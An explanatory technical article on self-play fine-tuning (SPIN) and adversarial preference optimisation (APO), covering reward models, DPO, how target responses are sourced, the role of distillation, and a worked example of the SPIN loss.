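# Self-play fine-tuning and adversarial preference optimisation: training a language model against its own outputs without new preference labels

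## What the methods replace, and the ideas they build on

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) and adversarial preference optimisation (APO) are methods for improving a language model that has already learned from example answers. In each round of training, the model answers a set of prompts, and the method pairs every answer with a fixed response to the same prompt, which a person or a stronger model wrote beforehand. The method always treats the fixed response as the better of the two, without anyone comparing them.

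*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SPIN, gives an example of two responses to a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The fixed target response opens with a disclaimer about current data, then says that buses have historically been the most popular choice and that the city also has good trains and taxis. The model's own response says that 55% of commuters go by car, 23% by public transport, 12% by bike and 10% on foot. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model made these numbers up.

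SPIN trains the language model directly on this pair, raising the probability of the target response relative to the one with invented percentages. APO, introduced in *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023), adds a second model, a reward model that scores responses. The reward model learns to score targets above the language model's responses, and the language model then trains to get higher scores. In the Southampton case, one round of SPIN removed the percentages. The new answer began with a disclaimer, as the target does, and named public transport. Neither method checks whether buses are the favourite. Both use a fixed ranking that always places the target first, and the main criticism of both is that this ranking is sometimes wrong.

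### Supervised fine-tuning

Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. It is a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

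Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given responses to given prompts. It minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where the average runs over the prompts and target responses in a dataset. The loss reaches its minimum when the policy's distribution matches the distribution that the targets came from.

In the Southampton example, SFT raises the probability of the answer about buses, token by token. The invented percentages don't appear in the loss, so their probability can fall only as a side effect.

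### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as preferred, $y_w$, and one as rejected, $y_l$. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model goes through SFT and then writes two answers to a prompt, and a human labeller picks one. More generally, the preference annotator who makes this choice can be a person, a reward model or another language model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that these relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, which is one reason the method spread.

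To learn from choices, one needs a model of how they come about. Most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance of a response winning depend on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

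Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities.

A reward model is a network $r_\phi$ that estimates these scores. It usually starts as a copy of the model after SFT, with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number, and it trains on the ranking loss

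$$L_{\text{rank}}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

The loss for a pair is about 0.13 if the preferred response gets a reward two points higher than the other response, and about 2.13 if its reward is two points lower, so training concentrates on the pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order.

The policy then trains to produce responses that score well, under a restraint:

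$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

$\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model, normally the one produced by SFT. It is unrelated to the target response, despite the similar name. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference policy's. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the policy moves away from the reference, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. It also stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

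### Direct preference optimisation

Optimising that objective with reinforcement learning is laborious. Because text is discrete, gradients cannot simply flow from the reward back through a sampled response, and the usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, needs several large models and constant sampling. Rafailov and colleagues avoided these difficulties with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

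The derivation starts from the fact that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution for any reward function $r$:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The best policy takes the reference policy and reweights each response by its exponentiated reward. The trouble is $Z(x)$, the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, because computing it means summing over every possible response. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward instead:

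$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term now depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both responses in a pair, and since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between scores, it cancels. What remains of the score, for the policy under training, is

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

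and putting it into the ranking loss gives a loss in terms of the policy itself:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The quantity $s_\theta$, called the implicit reward, replaces the reward model's score. It is positive when a response is more probable under the model being trained than under the reference policy, and negative when it is less probable.

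When training begins, the policy and the reference policy are usually identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss on each pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the implicit rewards become about 0.07 and −0.07, and the loss drops only to 0.63. With a small $\beta$, the policy's probabilities have to change a lot relative to the reference before the loss on a pair gets close to zero.

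Each training step raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with larger changes for pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the language model can degenerate. The formula rewards a growing difference between the two log-probabilities, but this difference can grow while both responses become less probable, provided that the rejected one falls faster. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) cites theoretical and experimental work on this failure. SPIN has the same problem because the loss that Chen and colleagues use has the same form as DPO's, with the target response in place of $y_w$.

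### On-policy and off-policy data

The source of the responses in the pairs matters. Data is on-policy when it comes from the policy being trained and off-policy when it comes from anywhere else, such as a person, another model or a much older version of the same model. In *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024) separate this from the distinction between online methods, which gather new examples during training, and offline methods, which use an existing dataset.

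Basic DPO is offline, meaning it trains only on a fixed set of preference pairs. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the field, its performance can suffer when those pairs cover few of the possible answers and the model's outputs come to differ from them. RLHF is less vulnerable to this because it trains the model on new responses that the model itself generates.

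*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that optimising a model on its own samples (on-policy data) was not always effective, and that data from a more distant source sometimes helped more. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points to earlier findings that relying heavily on on-policy data can make training unstable and significantly reduce performance. In SPIN and APO, the rejected response in each pair comes from the current policy or a recent version of it, while the preferred response is off-policy and never changes.

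### Why ordinary practice keeps buying labels

SPIN and APO start from different versions of one difficulty, which is that a fixed dataset stops being useful.

SPIN uses the same dataset as SFT. Chen and colleagues took zephyr-7b-sft-full, a seven-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on a collection of dialogues called Ultrachat200k, and gave it one more pass of SFT on the same data. Its average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six automatically scored tests, fell from 58.14 to 57.23. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped by three points, while two of the six scores rose slightly. In a separate run that started from the underlying pre-trained model, second and third passes brought an improvement of less than one per cent. These results show the plateau that SPIN is meant to get past, though they cover only one family of models and one dataset and so don't prove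 that repeated SFT always fails.

APO starts from the reward model. A reward model learns from responses that the policy wrote at some earlier point. Training then changes the policy, its new responses look less and less like the old ones, and the scores become unreliable just where the policy needs them. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, show that more data of the old kind need not cure this. Even with unlimited data, the best-fitting reward function depends on which policy wrote the responses, because a score sums up how a response fares against the others in the training set. (If human choices followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the dependence would vanish wherever the data reached. They do not.)

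*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes repeatedly improving chat models in a live product, gives an idea of the size of the effect. Its reward models picked the preferred response in roughly 55 to 60% of pairs from later batches of static chat data, but only 50 to 55% of pairs from interactive chats. Guessing would get 50%. When the team added the December 2024 batch to the training set, accuracy on that batch reached 74% for static and 67% for interactive chat. The comparison slightly favours the retrained model because it had learned from that batch, but a reward model with accuracy close to chance is of little use for guiding a policy.

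The usual remedy is to pay for new comparisons. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) collected reward-model data for the chat models every week by having people judge responses from the latest policy. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes the same practice in several projects and warns against the cheap alternative of training a reward model on public preference datasets, whose responses come from other models. New labels work, but they cost money and delay training while people judge the responses.

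The reward model can also label the new responses itself. *West-of-N* (2024) tried this over several rounds, mixing these machine-labelled preferences one to one with human ones. The repeated rounds reduced the gains in accuracy on held-out human comparisons, but the reward model got better at picking good answers from the policy's current output. Accuracy on old pairs, the figure developers most often quote, can therefore be a poor guide to how well a reward model will judge responses from a policy that has since changed.

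### What the two methods do without

APO appeared in November 2023 and SPIN in January 2024. Both are presented as ways to improve a model without an external preference annotator, but that claim means something different for each method.

SPIN needs only a model and the SFT dataset of prompts and target responses. It pairs each target response with the model's own output, which serves as the rejected response. It therefore doesn't need existing preference pairs, whereas DPO needs someone to mark a winner and a loser for each prompt before training begins.

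APO needs an initial set of preference pairs. In the experiments these came from the Helpful and Harmless dataset, in which human annotators had chosen one of two responses to each query. The reward model keeps training on these comparisons alongside the new pairs, so the human judgements remain part of the loss throughout. APO needs no additional comparisons as the policy changes. GPT-4 wrote the target responses but did not judge which response in a training pair was better.

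Both methods still depend on annotation in the wider sense, because they need a source of target responses. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* acknowledges that a good written answer costs far more than a comparison between two existing ones. The methods save the most when the answers already exist, as they do after SFT.

Several methods with similar names work differently. In self-play preference optimisation, from Wu and colleagues, a model also plays against its previous version, but both responses in a comparison come from the policy, and a small preference model, PairRM, judges them. Nash learning from human feedback, from Munos and colleagues, likewise depends on a learned preference model, and looks for a policy whose responses no rival policy can beat on average. *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to rewrite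 prompts so that they draw out harmful answers, while another learns to resist them from existing preferred and rejected responses.

### How the results are measured

Besides the leaderboard, two benchmarks recur in this literature, and both use a language model as the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if the two answers were equally long. The method fits a regression with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then sets the length term to zero.

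Without the correction, a method that merely taught a model to write longer answers could look like a large success. When Dubois and colleagues asked the baseline model to be concise or to be detailed, its uncorrected win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. With the correction, the range narrowed to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. A strong model such as GPT-4 grades the answers out of ten. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. GPT-4 was less reliable when two answers were very similar, and kept the same verdict in only 65% of cases when their order was swapped.

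## Choosing the target responses

SPIN and APO always rank the target response first, so the label on a pair adds no information. Anything the model learns about quality must come from the text of the targets, and therefore from whoever wrote them. Choosing that author amounts to making one preference judgement for every prompt in the dataset, before training starts and without looking at the pairs.

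Suppose an annotator comparing the pairs would prefer the target on a share $q$ of the prompts. The fixed ranking then reverses the annotator's preference on the remaining $1-q$. If every target's reward is two points higher than the other response's on the Bradley-Terry scale, $q$ is 88%. Of 50,000 pairs, the number in SPIN's first round, about 6,000 would then train the model towards the response the annotator liked less. If the rewards were equal, half of the pairs would be labelled the wrong way round.

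### What the methods consume

ChatGPT wrote both the questions and the target responses used in SPIN's experiments, although Chen and colleagues describe the targets as human-annotated data. The targets came from UltraChat200k, a selection of 200,000 dialogues from a corpus of about 1.4 million. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023), which introduced the corpus, describes generating the dialogues through OpenAI's Turbo APIs by having two instances of ChatGPT talk to each other. One was instructed to imitate a human user and ask questions, and the other answered them.

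*Adversarial Preference Optimization* is more open about the substitution. GPT-4 wrote its "golden" answers to 20,000 queries from the Helpful and Harmless dataset because there was no budget for human writers. The paper assumes that these answers are good enough to be targets for seven-billion-parameter models, and lists the lack of human-written answers among its limitations. Another 66,000 queries have no targets. The policy writes four responses to each, and the current reward model scores them, which takes 264,000 scores per pass but no calls to an outside judge.

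These inputs can be compared with those of three other methods. The first is ordinary DPO, which was used to train zephyr-7b-beta, the model that Chen and colleagues compare with SPIN. *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) proposes SPAC, which trains on an existing preference dataset and also pushes down the model's fresh responses relative to those already in the dataset. In Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), an annotator rates the target together with several of the model's own responses, and any of them can win. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) re-implemented DNO, using GPT-4o both to write the targets and to rate the responses.

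| Method | Prompts | Target responses | Existing preference pairs | New labels | Outside judge calls during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 50,000 | 50,000, from OpenAI's Turbo models | none | none | none |
| APO | 20,000 for the reward model, 66,000 for the policy | 20,000, from GPT-4 | 20,000, with human choices | none | none |
| DPO (zephyr-7b-beta) | those in the pairs | none | about 62,000, with GPT-4's judgements | none | none |
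| SPAC | those in the pairs | none beyond the pairs | a full dataset | none | none |
| DNO (Tsai and colleagues) | 63,967 | one per prompt, from GPT-4o | none | a rating for every response | about 64,000 |

Tsai and colleagues recorded roughly 126,000 calls to GPT-4o for a full run, about half to write the targets and half to rate responses. A fixed ranking makes the rating calls unnecessary.

### People or a stronger model

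Written answers from people cost more than comparisons and vary in quality. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) suggest in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that quality varies because detailed answers are hard work, people who write them in bulk have little reason to make the effort, and some don't know enough about the subject. The same people may well prefer long, detailed answers when they only have to choose between two. Human-written targets can therefore be worse than the answers human annotators would choose, which lowers $q$.

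Sharma and colleagues point out, however, that judging language model responses may take more computation than writing one, because a judge has to read the prompt and both responses before choosing. A stronger model is therefore an attractive source of targets. Its answers may take less computation than a judge's choices, and they make the fixed ranking true more often.

The target responses also affect how a good result should be interpreted. Training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, its teacher, is called distillation, and it can work without any self-play. When a stronger model wrote the targets, it can be hard to tell whether an improvement came from distillation or self-play. In the Southampton example, the model improved by dropping the invented percentages, but it may have learned this, along with the opening disclaimer, by imitating ChatGPT's style. Chen and colleagues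 conclude that SPIN needs no additional human data and no feedback from stronger models. They are right about feedback, since no stronger model judged any responses, but a stronger model wrote every answer that SPIN treated as the better one.

In APO the teacher influences the policy less directly, through a score and never through text to copy. GPT-4 was also one of the judges in the final evaluation, which is a reason for caution, although human annotators who compared responses to 100 queries also favoured the APO models. Tsai and colleagues cite a measurement of how much a judge favours models trained on text from a related source. The average bias score was about 24% when the judge and the source were the same model and 3 to 9% when they came from the same family.

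### The run that separates the two

To measure how much of a gain comes from the targets alone, a practitioner needs to run SFT on the same target responses, from the same checkpoint and with the same compute. The compute for SPIN has to include generating the rejected responses, and for APO it has to include training the reward model and scoring with it. Each run also needs its own learning rate and a checkpoint chosen on held-out prompts. The targets explain the gain if SFT does as well as self-play, but if self-play stays ahead, training against the model's own outputs has added something. Repeating the self-play run with targets from a weaker teacher would then show how much its results depend on the teacher.

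The further SFT that Chen and colleagues ran on UltraChat200k comes close to this control. Both methods took their targets from the same source, so SPIN's lead over SFT cannot be due to a better teacher. The training budgets are harder to compare. SPIN's four rounds trained on 50,000 pairs and then three times on 100,000, for two epochs each. Pairs were therefore presented 700,000 times, and each time both responses went through the policy and the reference policy. SPIN also had to generate 200,000 responses. Three epochs of SFT process about 600,000 dialogues and need no generation or reference policy. Since SFT had almost stopped improving by then, a few more epochs would probably not have closed the gap, though a different learning rate might have.

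*Adversarial Preference Optimization* also fine-tuned models directly on the golden answers, and they scored below the ones that combined APO with DPO.

### Sharma and colleagues' comparison

In February 2024, Sharma and colleagues published the best-known test of distillation as an explanation. They studied a related method, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model labels the preferences. Many projects at the time fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then improved it with preferences from GPT-4. The study asked whether the preferences helped, or whether GPT-4 was simply a better source than GPT-3.5.

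Sharma and colleagues took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and several base models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families. The RLAIF runs began with SFT on 10% of the prompts. For the other 90%, they paired a teacher's answer with one from the fine-tuned model, used GPT-4 or Claude to label the better one, and trained with DPO. The pairs are like SPIN's, except that a judge picks the winner. They chose these pairs over two samples from the policy because the resulting models were better. The competing runs used only SFT, on answers to all the prompts. They scored each model by its AlpacaEval win rate against an older OpenAI model. The judge was the same in training and evaluation, which should have favoured RLAIF.

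When GPT-3.5 wrote the SFT answers, adding AI feedback raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points in some cases. But SFT alone on GPT-4's answers matched or beat that pipeline for every base model, and SFT on Claude's answers did the same when Claude was the judge. When GPT-4 both wrote the answers and judged the pairs, feedback added little or nothing over SFT. Most of the apparent benefit of feedback had come from using a judge stronger than the model that wrote the SFT data.

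The comparison was not perfectly even, because Sharma and colleagues tried three learning rates for SFT and only one for DPO. Their explanation also doesn't fully fit the language-model experiments. It comes from a simulation with 100 possible responses, in which they set the teacher's typical answer at about the 80th percentile of quality and the student's at about the 40th. Imitating the teacher beat learning from preferences there because the student's samples contained nothing good enough to reinforce. In the language-model experiments, however, one response in every pair came from the teacher, so there were good answers to reinforce. A further test suggests that the difference lies in the base model instead. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% when it trained on preferences over its own family's responses and 68.5% on preferences over Llama 7B's. Llama 7B reached only 45.0% and 47.6%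 on the two sets of responses.

The result is more a warning about SPIN than a refutation of it. SPIN has no judge to make up for a weak teacher, so the target responses are its only source of information from outside the model. A developer who can get answers from a better model should therefore try plain SFT on those answers before running self-play on the old ones.

### What later work adds

Results from 2025 and 2026 confirm that it matters which model writes the target responses, but not that the strongest model is always best. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) kept the prompts fixed and collected answers from three reasoning models. SFT on answers from the strongest, DeepSeek-R1-0528, produced the best student, and SFT on answers from QwQ-32B produced the worst. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a family of small models from Mistral, found that a smaller teacher worked better than a much stronger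 one in pre-training, but that students benefited from the more capable teacher in post-training. A preference-tuned teacher was also substantially better than one that had only had SFT, and the advantage persisted after the student's own preference tuning. Answers from a preference-tuned teacher reflect earlier preference labels, even if the student's developer collects none.

The evidence is mixed on whether training on a model's own outputs beats SFT on the teacher's. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, studied on-policy distillation, where the student writes a response and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next token. Unlike SPIN, this method needs the teacher throughout training, but its advocates also claim that it beats SFT. Xie and colleagues reproduced four published comparisons, tuning each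 method's learning rate separately and giving SFT only teacher outputs that had passed a correctness check. The leads over SFT shrank from the published 5.5, 6.6, 34.3 and 6.0 points to 0.5, 2.8, 2.8 and 0.1. Much of the largest drop came before any tuning, because the ordinary SFT baseline scored 65.7 in the reproduction and 28.8 in the original. In their own experiments, changing only the learning rate moved SFT's validation score by up to 11.3 points, enough to create or hide a typical reported gain.

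*Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) trained a model to reconstruct a teacher's hidden reasoning from its final answer, and found that DPO worked better than SFT. The SFT version was trained on genuine reasoning traces, while the DPO version used the same traces as preferred responses and synthetic ones as rejected responses. The DPO version produced more faithful reconstructions and better training data for students. Faithfulness improved most on a family of teachers excluded from the preference training, so the model had learned more than the style of the teachers in its data. The pairs resemble SPIN's, though the task is much narrower than general conversation.

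The DNO experiments by Tsai and colleagues show how much a method's gains can depend on the teacher's text, even when a judge is used. Without GPT-4o's answers among the candidates, Llama 3.1 8B's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o was 37.0% instead of 43.9%, still about five points higher than before DNO training. The uncorrected win rate barely changed, so the drop depends on the correction for length, and each figure comes from a single run. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run SFT on the GPT-4o answers, a control that is needed in light of Sharma and colleagues' work.

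### Criteria for a choice

Coverage is the first consideration, because SPIN can build a pair only for a prompt that has a target. The prompts should resemble those the model will serve, and questions from a chatbot imitating a user may miss much of what real users ask. APO can also use prompts without targets, because its reward model can score responses to them, but the accuracy of those scores depends on how well the reward model generalises from prompts that have targets. Narrow coverage can also damage other abilities. When Xie and colleagues used SFT to teach a 1.7-billion-parameter model three interactive tasks, answers from 8-billion-parameter teachers lowered its scores on other benchmarks by an average of 14.8 points, compared with 5.4 for teachers of its own size.

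The targets should also be measurably better than what the current model writes. A few hundred comparisons are enough for a first check. If the target wins on 80% of 200 randomly chosen prompts, the standard error is just under three percentage points, and roughly a fifth of the pairs will have the wrong label. The judge should come from a different model family than the model that wrote the targets, and should see each pair in both orders. In Tsai and colleagues' first round, GPT-4o rated its own answers, which were the targets, at 4.86 out of 6 on average and Llama's at 3.28, but the target always came last in the list, so position could explain part of the difference. The check needs repeating as the model improves, and in this case the gap had vanished by the second round.

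Where a program can verify the answers, as in mathematics or database queries, filtering out the wrong ones is an easy way to raise $q$. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, filtering added 6.5 and 7 percentage points to the share of the teachers' gains that the student acquired through SFT.

Finally, the developer needs permission to train on the text. Terms of service for commercial models can restrict the use of their outputs to train other models, and a permissive licence on a published dataset doesn't necessarily remove those restrictions. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom worked at the Toyota Research Institute, state that they used the GPT and Claude answers only for scientific evaluation and that the institute uses no data from OpenAI or Anthropic internally. A company that avoids such data would have to take its targets from people or from an open-weight model whose licence permits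 training on its outputs, and measure the quality gap again for that source.

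## Building the pairs and the loss in self-play fine-tuning

The only data SPIN requires beyond a dataset of prompts and target responses is the model's own answers to the same prompts. It trains the model on both sets of responses using a loss function, then repeats the process.

### One round, line by line

Chen and colleagues start with the SFT dataset, a model that has already been through SFT, and a chosen number of rounds. Let $\pi_t$ be the model at the start of a round. The round has five steps:

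1. Make a frozen copy of $\pi_t$.
2. For every prompt $x$ in the dataset, sample one response $y'$ from the frozen copy.
3. Pair $y'$ with the target response $y$, and count the target as the preferred one.
4. Train the policy, which begins the round identical to the frozen copy, to lower the SPIN loss on these pairs.
5. Call the trained policy $\pi_{t+1}$, and go back to step 1 with its weights.

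The frozen copy writes the rejected responses. It is also the reference policy, so the loss measures every change in probability against it.

In the code that Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) published, each training example has two fields, "real" and "generated". Both contain the same user prompt, followed by the target response in "real" and the model's response in "generated". The field names identify the preferred response, so there is no score or separate label. The generation script reads only the prompts and produces every response before training starts. The rejected responses are therefore on-policy at the first training step and slightly out of date at every later one. UltraChat200k contains multi-turn dialogues, but Chen and colleagues used only the opening question and its answer.

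From the second round onwards, the code departs from the printed algorithm by training on the new pairs together with those from the previous round, so half of the rejected responses come from an older model. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, point out that the loss still uses only the latest model as its reference policy. They call this inconsistent because DPO, as they describe it, takes its responses from the reference policy. Chen and colleagues mention the mixing when they describe their experiments, but their theory covers only the case where one model writes all the rejected responses and serves as the reference.

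### Scoring targets above the model's responses

Chen and colleagues derive the loss from a game between two players. The main player is a function $f(x,y)$ that scores responses and is trained to distinguish targets from the model's own output. The opponent is a language model trained to write responses that the main player can't distinguish from targets. This resembles a generative adversarial network, where one network produces samples and another is trained to distinguish them from real data, except that in SPIN a single language model ends up as both players.

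The simplest goal for the main player is to make the average gap between the two kinds of score as large as possible:

$$\max_f \; \mathbb{E}\big[f(x,y) - f(x,y')\big],$$

where $y$ comes from $p_{\text{data}}$, the distribution of target responses, and $y'$ comes from $\pi_t$. This is equivalent to minimising a linear loss, $-m$, where $m$ is the gap for a pair.

This objective has no maximum. If a function scores targets one point higher on average than the model's responses, multiplying it by a thousand widens the gap to a thousand points without making the function any better at distinguishing them. With continued training, the scores of the model's responses would fall towards minus infinity. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* rejects the linear loss for the same reason in a related derivation.

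Chen and colleagues therefore use the logistic loss:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x,y) - f(x,y')\big)\big], \qquad \ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m}).$$

Since $\ell(m)$ equals $-\log\sigma(m)$, this is the same ranking loss that trains a reward model. It is never negative, and it flattens quickly as the gap between the scores grows. Widening the gap from five points to ten lowers the logistic loss by less than 0.007, whereas the linear loss would fall by five. Inflating the scores therefore reduces the logistic loss very little once the order is clear.

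It still brings some benefit. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* that SPIN's scores can in principle grow without limit under either loss.

### Turning two players into one network

The opponent's task is to find a policy whose responses score well under the new function $f_{t+1}$ without moving too far from the current model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[f_{t+1}(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_t(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

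This is the KL-penalised objective from RLHF, with $f_{t+1}$ in place of the reward model and $\pi_t$ in place of the original SFT model. Chen and colleagues write $\lambda$ for the coefficient that DPO calls $\beta$. The solution has the same form too:

$$\hat\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{f_{t+1}(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}.$$

As in DPO, nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model. There is also no guarantee that any setting of the model's weights produces $\hat\pi$. Chen and colleagues deal with both problems by restricting the main player to scoring functions of one kind:

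$$f_\theta(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}.$$

The main player's score is now the implicit reward, with the previous model as the reference policy. Training the main player means training the weights $\theta$ of a language model.

Suppose this training ends at $\pi_{t+1}$. The exponential in the opponent's solution then equals $\pi_{t+1}/\pi_t$, and multiplying it by $\pi_t$ gives $\pi_{t+1}$. These probabilities already sum to one, so $Z(x) = 1$. The network trained to score responses is therefore also the opponent's best policy. Updating the opponent only requires copying the weights, as in step 5, without a second round of optimisation.

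In effect, the restriction on $f$ excludes only scoring functions whose implied policy a language model cannot represent. Any other scoring function can be turned into a log-ratio of this kind by adding a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels out of the gap.

Putting the restricted score into the logistic loss gives the final objective:

$$L_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1+e^{-m_\theta}\big)\big], \qquad m_\theta = \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}.$$

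The margin $m_\theta$ is the target's implicit reward minus that of the model's response. The KL penalty no longer appears as a separate term, and $\lambda$ affects training only through the margin.

### One pair in numbers

Take $\lambda = 0.1$, the value Chen and colleagues used in their first three rounds. Suppose training raises the log-probability of a target from −60 at the start of a round to −55, and lowers that of the model's response from −40 to −44.

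| | Start of the round | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the target | −60 | −55 |
| Log-probability of the model's response | −40 | −44 |
| Implicit reward of the target | 0 | 0.5 |
| Implicit reward of the model's response | 0 | −0.4 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.9 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.341 |
| Gradient weight | 0.5 | 0.289 |

The margin after training is $0.1 \times [5 - (-4)] = 0.9$, and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-0.9}) = 0.341$. The last row comes from the gradient of the loss for a single pair:

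$$\nabla_\theta L = -\lambda\,\sigma(-m_\theta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big].$$

The factor $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ scales the pair's contribution to the gradient. It starts at 0.5 for every pair and has dropped to 0.289 for this one. If training had moved the margin the same distance in the wrong direction, to −0.9, the factor would be 0.711.

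The target is now 148 times as probable as before, and the model's response is 55 times less probable, but the model's response is still about 60,000 times as probable as the target. The loss depends only on how much each probability has changed since the start of the round, not on which response is now more likely.

As with DPO, the margin can grow while both responses become less probable. If the target's log-probability fell from −60 to −62 and that of the model's response fell from −40 to −51, the margin would again be 0.9 and the loss 0.341. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) reports that in SPIN's second and third rounds, the log-probabilities of the targets fell below those of the model's responses. It attributes this to the mismatch between SPIN's score and the probabilities the model uses to generate text.

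At the end of the round, the trained model becomes the new reference policy, so the same pair again has a margin of zero and a loss of 0.693. Because the official code reuses each round's pairs in the next one, training on this pair resumes with the full weight of 0.5.

### How SPIN differs from DPO

With the logistic loss, SPIN's objective is the DPO loss with the target as the preferred response, the model's own response as the rejected one and the previous model as the reference. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) built both methods into a training toolkit at NVIDIA, and in *NeMo-Aligner* they call the two loss functions identical. Alami and colleagues likewise write SPIN as a loop around the DPO loss. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe the methods as fundamentally different and give three reasons.

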